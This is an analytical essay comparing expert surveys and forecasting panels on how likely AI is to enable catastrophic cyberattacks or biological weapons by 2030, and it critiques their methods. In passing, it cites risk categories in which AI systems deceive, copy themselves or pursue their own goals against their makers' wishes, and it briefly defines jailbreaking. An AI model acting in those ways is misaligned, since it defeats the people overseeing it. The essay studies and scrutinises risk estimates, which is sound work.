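# Expert Estimates of AI-Enabled Cyberattacks and Weapons Within Five Years, Compared With the Evidence

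## What expert probabilities are and how they can be checked

Since 2022, several research groups have asked AI specialists, biologists, security experts and experienced forecasters how likely AI is to contribute to a major cyberattack, or to the making and use of a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Their estimates for the next five years differ by a factor of a hundred or more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts, who on average gave a 21% probability that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks will cause a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a panel survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave an AI-related global catastrophe by 2030 a probability of 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1%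 if it progresses rapidly.

The two groups answered different questions. In the survey, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to things like democracy. In the panel, it meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, but from any AI-related cause, not only weapons and cyberattacks. The panel's higher threshold should give a lower probability, but it is harder to say whether it should be 260 times lower. That depends first on what an expert's probability represents.

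### Elicited probabilities

Expert elicitation is a structured way of asking experts for probabilities or quantities when direct data are lacking. Granger Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, describes it as seeking "carefully reasoned judgments from experts about an uncertain quantity or process". A probability obtained this way is subjective, meaning that it measures how strongly a person believes that something will happen. Someone who answers 1% finds the event about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of a hundred, but the figure is a judgment rather than a measured frequency.

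The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on quantitative pest risk assessment* advises assessors to estimate a probability statistically if they have reliable data on how often similar things happened before, and to use expert judgement otherwise. Such data almost never exist for catastrophes. Analysts of nuclear accidents, earthquakes and volcanoes have used expert probabilities for more than fifty years, according to *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*. The same paper warns against returning to the unstructured habits of the 1960s, which the field calls BOGSAT, for "a bunch of guys sitting around a table". Data on AI misuse are also scarce. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) say in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that they consult experts because few harms can be traced to AI.

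Even when they give no number, people who debate AI policy assume that the risk is large enough, or small enough, to justify what they propose, as the economist Ezra Karger argues in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. A published figure at least lets others say how far their own estimates are from it. Words are a poor replacement, because one reader may take "unlikely" to mean 20% and another may take it to mean one in a million. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, the paper behind Morgan's talk, treats purely verbal statements of uncertainty as inadequate, but it also counts overconfidence among the problems with numbers.

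Morgan also cautions that elicitation is not a low-cost substitute for doing the science. Saeri and colleagues write that their averages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Their 21% could therefore be an accurate measure of what the panel believed and still be a poor guide to the actual risk.

### Ways of asking

In a one-off survey, each person answers alone and the organisers combine the answers. This is quick, and it avoids open discussion of dangerous subjects. To avoid such discussion, the organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting exercise of 2022, put their question about engineered pathogens in a separate survey instead of the main event (*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*). The drawback of a one-off survey is that answers from people who misread the question stay in the average.

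A Delphi study is meant to catch such mistakes by asking experts more than once. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed the method in the 1950s. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* lists its features as anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and a statistical summary of the answers. Participants give a first estimate with their reasons. The organisers send back the spread of answers and the reasons without names, and everyone may then revise. Anonymity makes it harder for a prominent expert to sway the others. According to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a three-round study takes three to four months, experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour, and there is seldom a budget to reconvene them when the evidence changes. If the answers converge, that may be because participants learned something, or because they felt more comfortable near the middle of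 the group.

A forecasting panel surveys the same people repeatedly. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which produced the 0.08% figure, surveys its members every month, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains. Its organisers try to write questions precisely enough that they can score the answers later. Such panels often include superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments. A superforecaster usually knows less virology than a virologist but has shown some skill at estimating the probability of uncertain events. In the 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters had four months and incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group materially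 changed the other's views, and the specialists, who began more pessimistic, remained so.

Any of these formats can carry a conditional forecast, which is a probability given on the assumption that something else happens first. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked biosecurity and biology experts for such forecasts in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's memo on that study, the median expert's yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic rose from 0.3% to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match a top team of virologists on a particular test. The 1.5% does not account for how likely AI is to reach that level, so quoting it without its condition can make forecasters sound more alarmed than they were.

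### Mean and median

Suppose ten people estimate the chance of some disaster and answer 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 0.5%, 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 1% and 50%. The median, the midpoint when the answers are put in order, is 0.5%. The mean, their sum divided by ten, is 5.5%. Nine of the ten people answered 1% or less, and without the 50% answer the mean would be under 0.6%.

Actual estimates of the probability of rare events also vary widely. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%. A quarter of the panel answered 0.005% or less and another quarter answered 1% or more, a difference of at least 200-fold.

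Neither the median nor the mean is the correct summary. The median is the panel's middle answer and is unaffected by how high the highest answers are. The mean includes the full value of every answer, so one person's extreme answer can largely determine it, whether that person is confused or is the only one who has understood the problem. Saeri and colleagues report means, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports mostly medians. Some of the gap between 21% and 0.08% may therefore come from how the answers were summarized, especially since Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about how much probability to put on the catastrophic end of the scale.

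### From capability to harm

Uplift is how much more successful a person or group is at a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use. A chatbot that correctly explains a laboratory technique, for example, gives no uplift to someone who would have found the same explanation in a textbook. A risk estimate also needs a comparison, usually with the baseline risk, which is the estimated probability or loss without the AI capability in question.

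Arguments about AI and weapons often run four different claims together:

1. A model can do a task, such as answering hard questions about viruses or finding a flaw in a program.
2. A person does better at the task with the model than without it.
3. Someone attempts an attack.
4. The attack causes mass harm.

Evidence for any one of these is weak evidence for the next. A model may give excellent advice that a beginner lacks the practical skill to carry out. Most people who could mount an attack don't want to, and attacks that happen can fail or do little damage. Murray and colleagues express this by multiplying how often someone starts a chain of events by the probability that the whole chain succeeds and by the harm if it does.

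The first two terms are multiplied together, as in this example with invented numbers. If someone tries a certain attack once every twenty years, and each try has a 2% chance of working, the yearly probability of a successful attack is 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%. If AI doubles the chance of success, the yearly probability rises to 0.2%. If the prospect of AI help also doubles the number of attempts, it rises to 0.4%. If AI only speeds up a step that was never the obstacle, the probability stays at 0.1%, even if the model does very well on a test of that step.

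*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does this kind of conversion with real inputs. It supposes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and helps them plan an attack. The yearly probability of an epidemic started by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the report equates with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. (That works out at roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.) A trial could in principle measure the ten-percentage-point increase, but the rest of the calculation depends on historical cases and further expert judgement.

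A claim about risk needs both a believable account of how AI would lead to harm and a sound test of that account. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found uncertainty in both and concluded that the evidence at the time did not support popular fears about AI and biology. That conclusion applied to the models and studies of 2024, but claims about risk still need both the account and the test.

### Four kinds of check

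The most direct way to check forecasters is to wait and see what happens, but this works poorly for rare events. *Radar Maxima* (2025), a weather-forecasting paper, explains that a forecast between 0% and 100% is neither right nor wrong on one occasion, and that judging the forecaster takes many occasions, which rare events do not supply. Even with a year of rainfall data, the paper's results for the heaviest downpours are not statistically significant.

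This problem is much worse for catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 21% probability, another gives it 0.08%, and a reader considers them equally likely to be right. If five years pass without the event, the reader's confidence in the first forecaster should fall only from 50% to about 44%, because the first had given that outcome a probability of 79% and the second 99.92%. If the event did happen, that confidence should rise to about 99.6%.

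Researchers therefore score forecasters on smaller questions that resolve sooner but are less relevant. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call this a trade-off between rigour and relevance, and recommend practice in simulated worlds for people who must judge probabilities below 1%. The smaller questions have so far been little help in judging the larger ones. When 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported no significant link between a person's accuracy and their views on long-term risk. Karger describes a later project with 22 people, in which one camp put the risk from AI at 25% and the other at 0.1%. Participants said how they would revise their views depending on the answers to questions about events by 2030, and the most useful question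 was expected to narrow the gap by about one percentage point. Karger told Rodriguez, "We don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

Controlled trials test uplift by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI, so a difference in results larger than chance would produce must come from the AI. Parry and colleagues also used such a trial to test forecasters. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks of laboratory work. Of those with language models, 5.2% finished the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference well within chance. The median forecaster had expected 27% in the AI group, which is evidence that the panel had overrated what the models of mid-2025 could do for beginners. When the forecasters learned the result, their median probability of a major outbreak fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. That small change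 is defensible, because the trial could not show how many people want to start an epidemic or what a trained biologist could do with a later model.

Tests of model capability are far cheaper, and researchers can repeat them on every new release. Most are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare models. They work well for detecting when the condition in a conditional forecast has been met. For example, most participants in the study by Williams and colleagues did not expect AI to match the top virology team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

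Murray and colleagues object to treating such a score as a measure of risk, because capability is only the source of a risk and benchmarks measure even capability by proxy. Results can also depend as much on the test as on the system being tested. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (Le, 2026) compares careful studies of software that detects intruders on a network. One study ranks a method called random forest first, with 99.9% accuracy, while two others each rank a different kind of neural network first. Le thinks differences in how the studies ran their evaluations explain the contradiction better than differences between the algorithms do.

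Only recorded attacks are direct evidence of whether people attempt attacks and what harm follows. For cybercrime, many cases are recorded. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. These totals do not show how much AI contributed, and losses can rise for many other reasons. The totals also exclude losses that victims never noticed or reported.

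For biological weapons, the useful record is mostly a lack of events, which Murray and colleagues treat as an upper bound on the risk. The bound is loose, because if fifty years pass without an event of some kind, the usual 95% statistical limit still allows a yearly probability of almost 6%. Even a 21% probability over five years is less than 5% a year, so such a record would not rule it out. Most of any such record also comes from years when attackers had no capable AI.

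## The MIT and Queensland survey of 272 experts

The 21% figure comes from a Delphi study that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland ran between September and November 2025. Saeri and colleagues wanted to rank AI risks so that governments and companies would know which to deal with first. They took 24 risks from an existing catalogue, including loss of privacy, unemployment, fraud, and "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". Their scale of harm therefore had to cover both biased hiring software and nuclear weapons, which causes many of the difficulties with the 21% figure. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers say it had no influence on the data or their interpretation.

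### The panel

To qualify as experts, respondents needed at least two years' work on AI risk or governance, or at least three substantial publications on the subject. The organisers invited 826 people who were in their own database or had been nominated by a colleague, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other respondents, roughly 109 of the 272, came through professional networks or put themselves forward on a public form. The organisers could not track response rates for those two routes.

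The experts came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America. Nearly half worked at universities, nine worked for leading AI companies and twelve for governments. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* also mentions staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes and risk managers from financial firms. Participants selected the risks on which they considered themselves knowledgeable and gave probabilities only for those. They did not have to know about weapons, biology or computer security to take part.

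Eighty-four experts ticked weapons and cyberattacks, compared with 163 for the lack of transparency in AI systems and 34 for environmental harm. The 21% is therefore the average estimate of at most 84 people, not all 272. Because one tick covered malware, military drones and pathogens, the ticks don't show how many of the 84 knew much about any one of them.

In September the experts gave their first answers and could add reasons. In October and November they received feedback in the form of charts, the written comments and summaries drafted by a language model. The forms already contained each person's earlier answers, so keeping them took no effort. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. Many panellists are among the paper's 188 authors, although a core team of five designed the study and analysed the results.

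### The question and the scale

For each risk, the organisers asked experts "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" between 2025 and 2030, according to the wording published by MIT FutureTech, the MIT group behind the study. Experts answered by dividing 100 points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who was sure of at least substantial harm but unsure how much worse it might get could put 60 points on "substantial", 30 on "severe" and 10 on "catastrophic". The organisers then averaged the experts' points for each level.

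Experts made their estimates twice, under different scenarios. In the business-as-usual scenario, governments and organisations add no new AI-specific risk measures. In the pragmatic-mitigations scenario, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks.

The scale describes each level for ten types of harm, four of which appear here:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Infrastructure | Democratic norms |
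|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No more than minor injuries | Under $10,000 | Brief local disruption at most | Minor violations at most |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | City-wide power cut | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Several towns lose services | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Nationwide internet blackout | Authoritarian takeover |
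| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Several countries without power | Global democratic collapse |

If a risk could cause several types of harm, experts had to rate it by the highest level that any type reached. A wave of online theft that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would therefore count as a catastrophe, as would an epidemic that killed two million people. Dividing the $100 billion threshold by the threshold of one million deaths values a life at $100,000, while regulators in rich countries are usually willing to spend millions of dollars to prevent a death. Saeri and colleagues concede that the same level may not be equally severe across types of harm. They suggest, for example, that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

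Press coverage can easily obscure this "or". Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens by giving a one-in-five probability that AI will acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do mass harm "that could kill millions". The article gives the full definition further down, but a reader of the first line would take the 21% for a probability of mass death, which the study does not estimate.

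### What the experts answered

For weapons and cyberattacks, the mean probability of catastrophe was 21.0% under business as usual (95% interval 15.1% to 27.5%) and 12% with pragmatic mitigations. The interval comes from bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the panel's own answers and averaging each one. It indicates how far the mean might move with another group of similar experts, but it doesn't account for mistakes that all such experts share.

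Only "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" had a higher figure, at 21.5%. Power centralization followed at 18.0%, competition between AI developers at 16.6% and false information at 12.8%. The intervals overlap heavily (power centralization's runs from 12.1% to 24.8%), so the order of the top few could easily be different in another sample.

In a separate question, all 272 experts saw all 24 risks and picked up to three that concerned them most. About 73 of them (26.8%) picked weapons and cyberattacks, more than any other risk. Power centralization came second with 23.5%. If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have received about 12.5%. Because this question didn't use the five-level scale or rely on self-declared expertise, it gives firmer evidence than the 21% that people who work on AI risk worry about weapons and cyberattacks, but it doesn't measure how likely they think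 a catastrophe is.

The fall from 21% to 12% is hard to interpret. The organisers described the mitigations in a single sentence because they feared that a concrete budget would steer the answers, and they accept that experts may have imagined quite different policies. They suggest that the highest risks may have fallen most because experts think these risks are easier to reduce, because work on them is already under way, or because high numbers have more room to fall, but they cannot separate these explanations with their data. The same people also answered for both scenarios, and few would give the same number after being told to assume that governments had made an effort. One panellist, commenting on a different risk, wondered how much of the shift came from a habit of moving answers by a round five or ten points.

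The published interval, which is 12.4 points wide, also allows a rough estimate of how much the experts disagreed. For a simple average of 84 answers, that width implies a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of about 29 points, or about 26 if only 66 people answered. Either is very large for a mean of 21%. A hypothetical split that would fit is a fifth of the experts answering 80% and the rest 6%. The real answers may be less extreme, but most of the panel could well have answered far below 21%.

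On the project's website, MIT's *Delphi findings* misleadingly describes the figure as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic", when no expert chose a single level.

### Cybercrime, drones and pathogens in one number

The category ranges from cheaper malware and autonomous weapons to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and high-yield explosives. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that it groups state weapons programmes with lone attackers using off-the-shelf AI tools. They did not split it because the survey was already long, with 24 risks, two scenarios and further ratings for industries and organisations.

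Readers cannot work out separate figures from the total. For example, an expert might give a cyber catastrophe a 15% probability, one from autonomous weapons 5% and one from CBRN weapons 2%. If the three are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − (0.85 × 0.95 × 0.98), or 21%. A second expert who swaps the cyber and CBRN figures would reach the same total but want very different policies.

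The written reasons suggest that many experts had cyberattacks in mind. The paper includes five comments on this category, selected partly for being representative. Only one explains a severity rating. Its writer argued that AI agents already win hacking competitions against humans, and that attackers and defenders both use them. Even if the two sides reached a balance, this expert wrote, large attacks would still get through by unfamiliar routes, and the best hope would be to recover quickly, as people do in earthquake zones. A second expert reported that tests on AI projects, in which hired specialists play the attacker, showed that criminals needed less skill than before. A third relied on measurements by METR, an organisation that tracks how long a task AI agents can complete. This expert wrote that if the trend continued, agents would be able to overcome any digital security problem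 by 2030 that anyone can solve today.

None of the five comments makes a case about biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. One mentions "bio and chem tooling", but only when saying who should be responsible for prevention. Peter Slattery, a member of the core team, also explained the high ranking mainly in terms of software. As Burnham reports in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, he said that AI is especially good at coding and that most modern infrastructure runs on code, which gives attackers many targets. Five comments and an interview are thin evidence of what 84 people think, but they are a reason not to quote the 21% as an estimate of AI-enabled bioterrorism.

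### The overlap with "dangerous capabilities"

Experts commented further on biology under the other high-scoring risk, "dangerous capabilities", which covers AI systems that could cause mass harm through deception, weapons development, hacking, persuasion or copying themselves. One comment concerns AI that helps non-experts make existing weapons and helps experts create new agents. Another warns of specialised biology models. A third expert thought that AI-enhanced drones had already caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine, which would put the risk at "severe" when the five-year period had barely begun.

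Saeri and colleagues assign a harm to weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a person to use the AI as a weapon, and to dangerous capabilities if it could come about through misuse, an accident or an AI system pursuing goals of its own. They admit that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly falls under both categories.

Adding 21.0% and 21.5% would therefore count some catastrophes twice. If the two figures described one group's beliefs, the probability of either kind of catastrophe would range from 21.5%, if every weapons catastrophe also counted as a dangerous-capabilities one, to 42.5%, if the two never coincided. The study's press release, MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), warns against combining the probabilities at all.

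The two figures are also hard to reconcile. The dangerous capabilities category covers most of what weapons and cyberattacks covers, plus accidents and AI systems acting against their makers' wishes, so it should be clearly more likely, but its estimate is only half a percentage point higher. The experts gave a third category, AI pursuing its own goals, about 17%, although much of that harm should also count as dangerous capabilities. Perhaps they thought all these catastrophes would tend to happen together. But different groups of experts rated the three risks, with 120 claiming knowledge of dangerous capabilities, and the procedure didn't require their answers to be consistent.

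### When losses reach $100 billion

The financial threshold for catastrophe was originally $10 billion. Saeri and colleagues tested the survey on six people, who thought aloud as they answered, and learned that this was too low because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. They raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level. One panellist asked where to put such losses, and anyone who counted them as catastrophic would have estimated a higher probability of catastrophe.

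Whether separate losses add up matters even more. The question covers harm "over the next 5 years", which suggests a total, but neither the question nor the scale specifies whether many small thefts can together count as one catastrophe. The reason given for raising the threshold also suggests a total, because it was a comparison with yearly damage. Axios, however, describes a catastrophic outcome as "an event".

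At least one expert, who wrote the severity comment on cyberattacks, added up losses over the five years. This expert put the threshold at $20 billion a year, which is $100 billion divided by five, and thought that attacks involving AI already "far" exceeded it. Anyone who agrees should put nearly all 100 points on "catastrophic", because losses would only have to continue at their present rate. Someone who pictures a single attack costing $100 billion would presumably put very few there. The mean of 21% suggests that most of the panel either did not add up losses this way or did not think AI accounted for so much of the damage. But even a minority who did both could have supplied a large part of the mean.

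Adding up losses also requires deciding which ones to attribute to AI. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025. Five years at that rate would total about $105 billion, without any growth or any victims who reported elsewhere. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to polish an email that would have worked anyway, the victim's whole loss might count as harm from AI, or none of it might. Commenting on another risk, a panellist asked whether the survey meant "absolute harm" or a contrast with a world without AI. The published instructions do not specify which. An expert who counted every crime in which AI played some part could therefore expect a catastrophe without believing that AI made criminals any more effective.

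### Five boxes and an answer near one fifth

Someone who knew nothing about a risk and spread the points evenly over five levels would give each level 20%. The panel's 21.0% is uncomfortably close to that.

The underlying problem is that the probability people give to an outcome depends on how the question divides up the possibilities, which psychologists call partition dependence. Suppose people are asked how likely it is that an unfamiliar town has a population of "under 10,000", "10,000 to 100,000" or "over 100,000". They will tend to give the last option a probability of about a third. If that option is split into "100,000 to a million" and "over a million", the two together will tend to get more than the single option did, although they cover the same range. The decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed this effect in experiments in 2005. They proposed that people start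 by giving every option the same probability and then adjust too little. The bias was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but specialists in decision analysis showed it too.

The results rule out the crudest version of this worry, that the experts simply entered 20 for all five severity levels. If they had, their answers would hardly have differed, but the interval implies that they differed greatly. Every risk would also have the same figure for catastrophe under business as usual, but the published figures range from below 10% to 21.5%. The average severity would be lower too. According to MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, the project numbers the levels from 1 to 5 and weights each by its probability. An even spread gives an average of 3.0, while weapons and cyberattacks scored 3.49. Without the 21 points on "catastrophic", the other 79 average about 3.1, compared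 with 2.5 if they were spread evenly over the lower four levels, so the experts clearly favoured "substantial" and "severe" over "negligible" and "minor".

A partial pull towards equal shares is harder to exclude. It can be written as

reported probability = *w* × 20% + (1 − *w*) × actual belief,

where *w* is the strength of the pull. For a reported 21%, the correction makes almost no difference, because the answer is already about where the pull would take it. With *w* at one quarter, the belief behind it would be 21.3%. The lower figures would change more. The 12% for weapons and cyberattacks under pragmatic mitigations would become 9%, and a reported 5% would become zero.

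That last case is interesting because no risk in the survey fell below 5%, even with mitigations. The list includes AI that works less well for some groups of people and AI whose decisions nobody can explain, neither of which is an obvious route to a million deaths. Perhaps experts were thinking of intangible catastrophes, such as global oppression. But a pull of one quarter would also turn a belief of zero into a reported 5%. If the pull was the same for every risk and the lowest answer was about 5%, it could not have been much stronger than one quarter, because a stronger pull would have raised even a belief of zero above 5%.

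The format could have raised the 21% itself, because some experts considered the lowest levels already impossible. One expert gave negligible and minor harm from disinformation only 0.1% each, reasoning that it had already killed people. An expert who reasons this way about cyberattacks has three levels left, and an even split gives each 33%. With the same pull of a quarter of the way toward an even split, a reported 21% would correspond to a belief of about 17%. If only "severe" and "catastrophic" remain, an even split is 50% and the belief is about 11%. On these assumptions, the format could account for anything from none of the 21% to almost half of it.

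Saeri and colleagues gave everyone the same five levels, so their study cannot directly measure the pull toward spreading points evenly. They say that small changes to the descriptions could move a risk across the 10% threshold. They have also published their data, so anyone can count how many of the 84 respondents spread their points evenly. A better test would randomly split a panel in half, give each half a different scale, one with the top level divided in two, and compare the totals.

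### The authors' own reservations

Saeri and colleagues describe their panel as specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters, and cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. They add that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues, and that experts rated only their own fields, where their concern may be greatest. These biases would all push the 21% up. They defend using specialists on the grounds that generalists would lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. That is a good reason to trust the ranking more than the percentages.

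In response to criticism that their percentages are inflated, the researchers say that estimates on forecasting platforms are within an order of magnitude of theirs. This is a loose test, since even an estimate of 2.1% would pass. They attribute the much lower figures from forecasting tournaments to a stricter definition of catastrophe.

The experts disagreed more about catastrophe for some risks than for others. The researchers think cybercrime is easier to judge than most of the other risks because experts can partly base their estimates on past cases. There are no such cases for dangerous capabilities or AI systems with goals of their own. The researchers propose following up with structured debates between experts who disagree and a separate study to agree on a scale of harm.

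Saeri and colleagues nonetheless argue that under many risk-management frameworks, a 10% probability of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable and safeguards would be compulsory. In the MIT Sloan press release, Neil Thompson, the team's senior member, makes the comparison with nuclear power and aviation. Limits in those industries usually apply to a defined failure of a particular reactor or aircraft, though, whereas the survey's threshold covers harm from anywhere in the world, perhaps added up over five years. If harm is counted that way, the probability for cars would be close to 100%, because road traffic kills more than a million people a year. The comparison with cars also partly supports the case for safeguards, since drivers need licences and insurance and cars have to pass safety tests. The measures that Saeri and colleagues suggest for AI include regulation, liability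 and mandatory insurance.

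## The forecast of AI-enabled epidemics by 46 experts and 22 forecasters

The survey of 272 experts combined pathogens, malware and military drones in one figure. A Forecasting Research Institute study published in July 2025 asked only about pathogens. Participants estimated the probability in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, an event that is fairly easy to recognise. They then estimated how that probability would change if AI could do certain things. AI did one of those things within months of their answers, so readers can already check part of the forecast.

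### The participants

The survey took place between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME, which had early access to the results. The 46 experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of an engineering biology consortium, researchers at biosecurity think tanks and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. Of these, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, about 11 in biosecurity only and about 8 in laboratory biology only. More than three quarters had a doctorate. The other 22 participants were superforecasters with strong records in geopolitical tournaments.

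These experts had much more relevant expertise than the MIT and Queensland panel, whose members could rate weapons without knowing any biology. However, they were not a random sample of biologists. People who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity probably worry more about AI-enabled biological threats than their colleagues do.

### A baseline of 0.3% a year

The median expert gave the epidemic a 0.3% probability in 2028, or about one such epidemic every 330 years. The forecast covers epidemics caused by accidents as well as attacks, but not natural ones. Parry and colleagues state this explicitly for the institute's later survey, where "human-caused" includes laboratory leaks.

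0.3% looks rather low for a forecast that includes accidents. The influenza epidemic of 1977 may have killed several hundred thousand people, and many virologists suspect that it began with a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. One such event in fifty years would suggest a yearly probability of about 2%. An expert who answers 0.3% presumably doubts that the epidemic began this way, or thinks that accidents on this scale have become much rarer.

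The superforecasters' results were similar to the experts', according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. In the 2022 tournament, the two groups had disagreed about the very worst outcomes. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the median superforecaster gave a catastrophe from engineered pathogens a probability of 0.8%, compared with 3% for the median biorisk expert, and that the groups' forecasts of human extinction from such pathogens differed by a factor of a hundred. But the experts expected fewer attacks with at least 100,000 deaths than the superforecasters did. The more recent agreement is about an epidemic of 100,000 deaths, so the two groups may still disagree about the very worst outcomes.

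Individual estimates can also differ widely even when group medians are similar. The institute's later panel had the same median of 0.3%, yet the middle half of its answers spanned a factor of 200. If the experts of 2025 were as divided, their starting estimates differed by far more than the widely reported factor of five.

### How the conditional questions worked

Each participant first estimated the probability for 2028 without any assumption. The organisers then described a test result and asked the participant to estimate the probability again, supposing that AI had achieved that result in the first quarter of 2026. The two-year gap left time for someone to use the new capability.

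The organisers repeated this for thirteen capabilities. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Another was performing strongly on long written questions about creating biological threats. The organisers also described a practical outcome in which AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus.

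The median expert's estimate of the annual probability rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists. That is about 7% over five years if the probability stayed at that level. Some of the other capabilities raised the estimate by a similar amount. For example, it was 1.25% if half of non-experts could make influenza.

The institute calls the 0.3% a baseline, but it isn't an estimate for a world in which AI lacks the capability. It is the participant's best guess for 2028, which should already allow for the chance that AI gets there. For a consistent forecaster, the figures have to satisfy

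P(epidemic) = P(match) × P(epidemic if match) + P(no match) × P(epidemic if no match).

The probability of a match by early 2026, multiplied by the 1.5% conditional probability of an epidemic, cannot exceed the total of 0.3%, so the probability of a match can be at most 0.3 ÷ 1.5, or 20%. If the forecaster gave it 10%, the probability of an epidemic without a match is about 0.17%. An epidemic is then nine times as likely with a match as without one, rather than the five times found by dividing 1.5% by 0.3%.

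That calculation treats the two medians as one person's answers, but they may come from different people. Suppose three experts give baselines of 0.1%, 0.3% and 2%, and their respective conditional answers are 1.5%, 0.4% and 2.5%. The medians are 0.3% and 1.5%, as in the study, yet two of the three experts think AI raises the risk by a third or less. The published medians therefore don't show that a typical expert expected a fivefold increase.

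The fivefold increase covers accidents as well as attacks, so the risk of attacks alone may rise by a different factor. If half of the 0.3% comes from laboratory leaks that AI doesn't affect, the risk of attacks has to rise ninefold, from 0.15% to 1.35%, to bring the total to 1.5%. But AI could also increase accidents by drawing more inexperienced people into work with viruses.

More basically, a conditional forecast doesn't isolate the effect of its condition. Someone who expected AI to match the virologists in 2032, and is told to assume that it did so in early 2026, would infer that AI is progressing about six years faster than they expected. They should then expect much more powerful systems in 2028, including ones better at planning, deception and everything else an attacker might want. Some of the rise to 1.5% may come from expecting those systems rather than from AI's advice on failed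 experiments.

This might explain why experts gave a slightly higher probability if a model scored highly on a written test (1.5%) than if half of all non-experts could synthesise influenza (1.25%). That is odd, because the latter would be an enormous change in the world, and a high test score is only a sign that such a change may be coming. The difference may well be noise in the medians of a small panel. Experts may also have thought that a model with that score would help with more viruses than influenza. Or participants may have made a similar upward adjustment whenever the organisers described an alarming capability, without thinking much about how alarming it was.

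### What safeguards would do

The experts were fairly optimistic about prevention. In the scenario where AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, their median forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if two sets of measures were both adopted.

The first set applied to AI models. Developers would have to protect them against jailbreaking, which means phrasing requests so that a model answers questions it is supposed to refuse. The most capable models would also have to be proprietary, so that nobody outside the company could download their weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. The second set applied to companies that make DNA and other nucleic acids to order. The major economies would require them to check each customer and the sequence ordered.

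The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% removes about nine tenths of the increase over the 0.3% baseline. Mandatory screening would presumably have lowered the risk below 0.3% even without the new AI capability, because it also hinders skilled virologists who don't need a chatbot. The risk AI adds in a world with these safeguards is the difference between 0.4% and that lower, unpublished figure, so it is presumably more than 0.1 percentage points.

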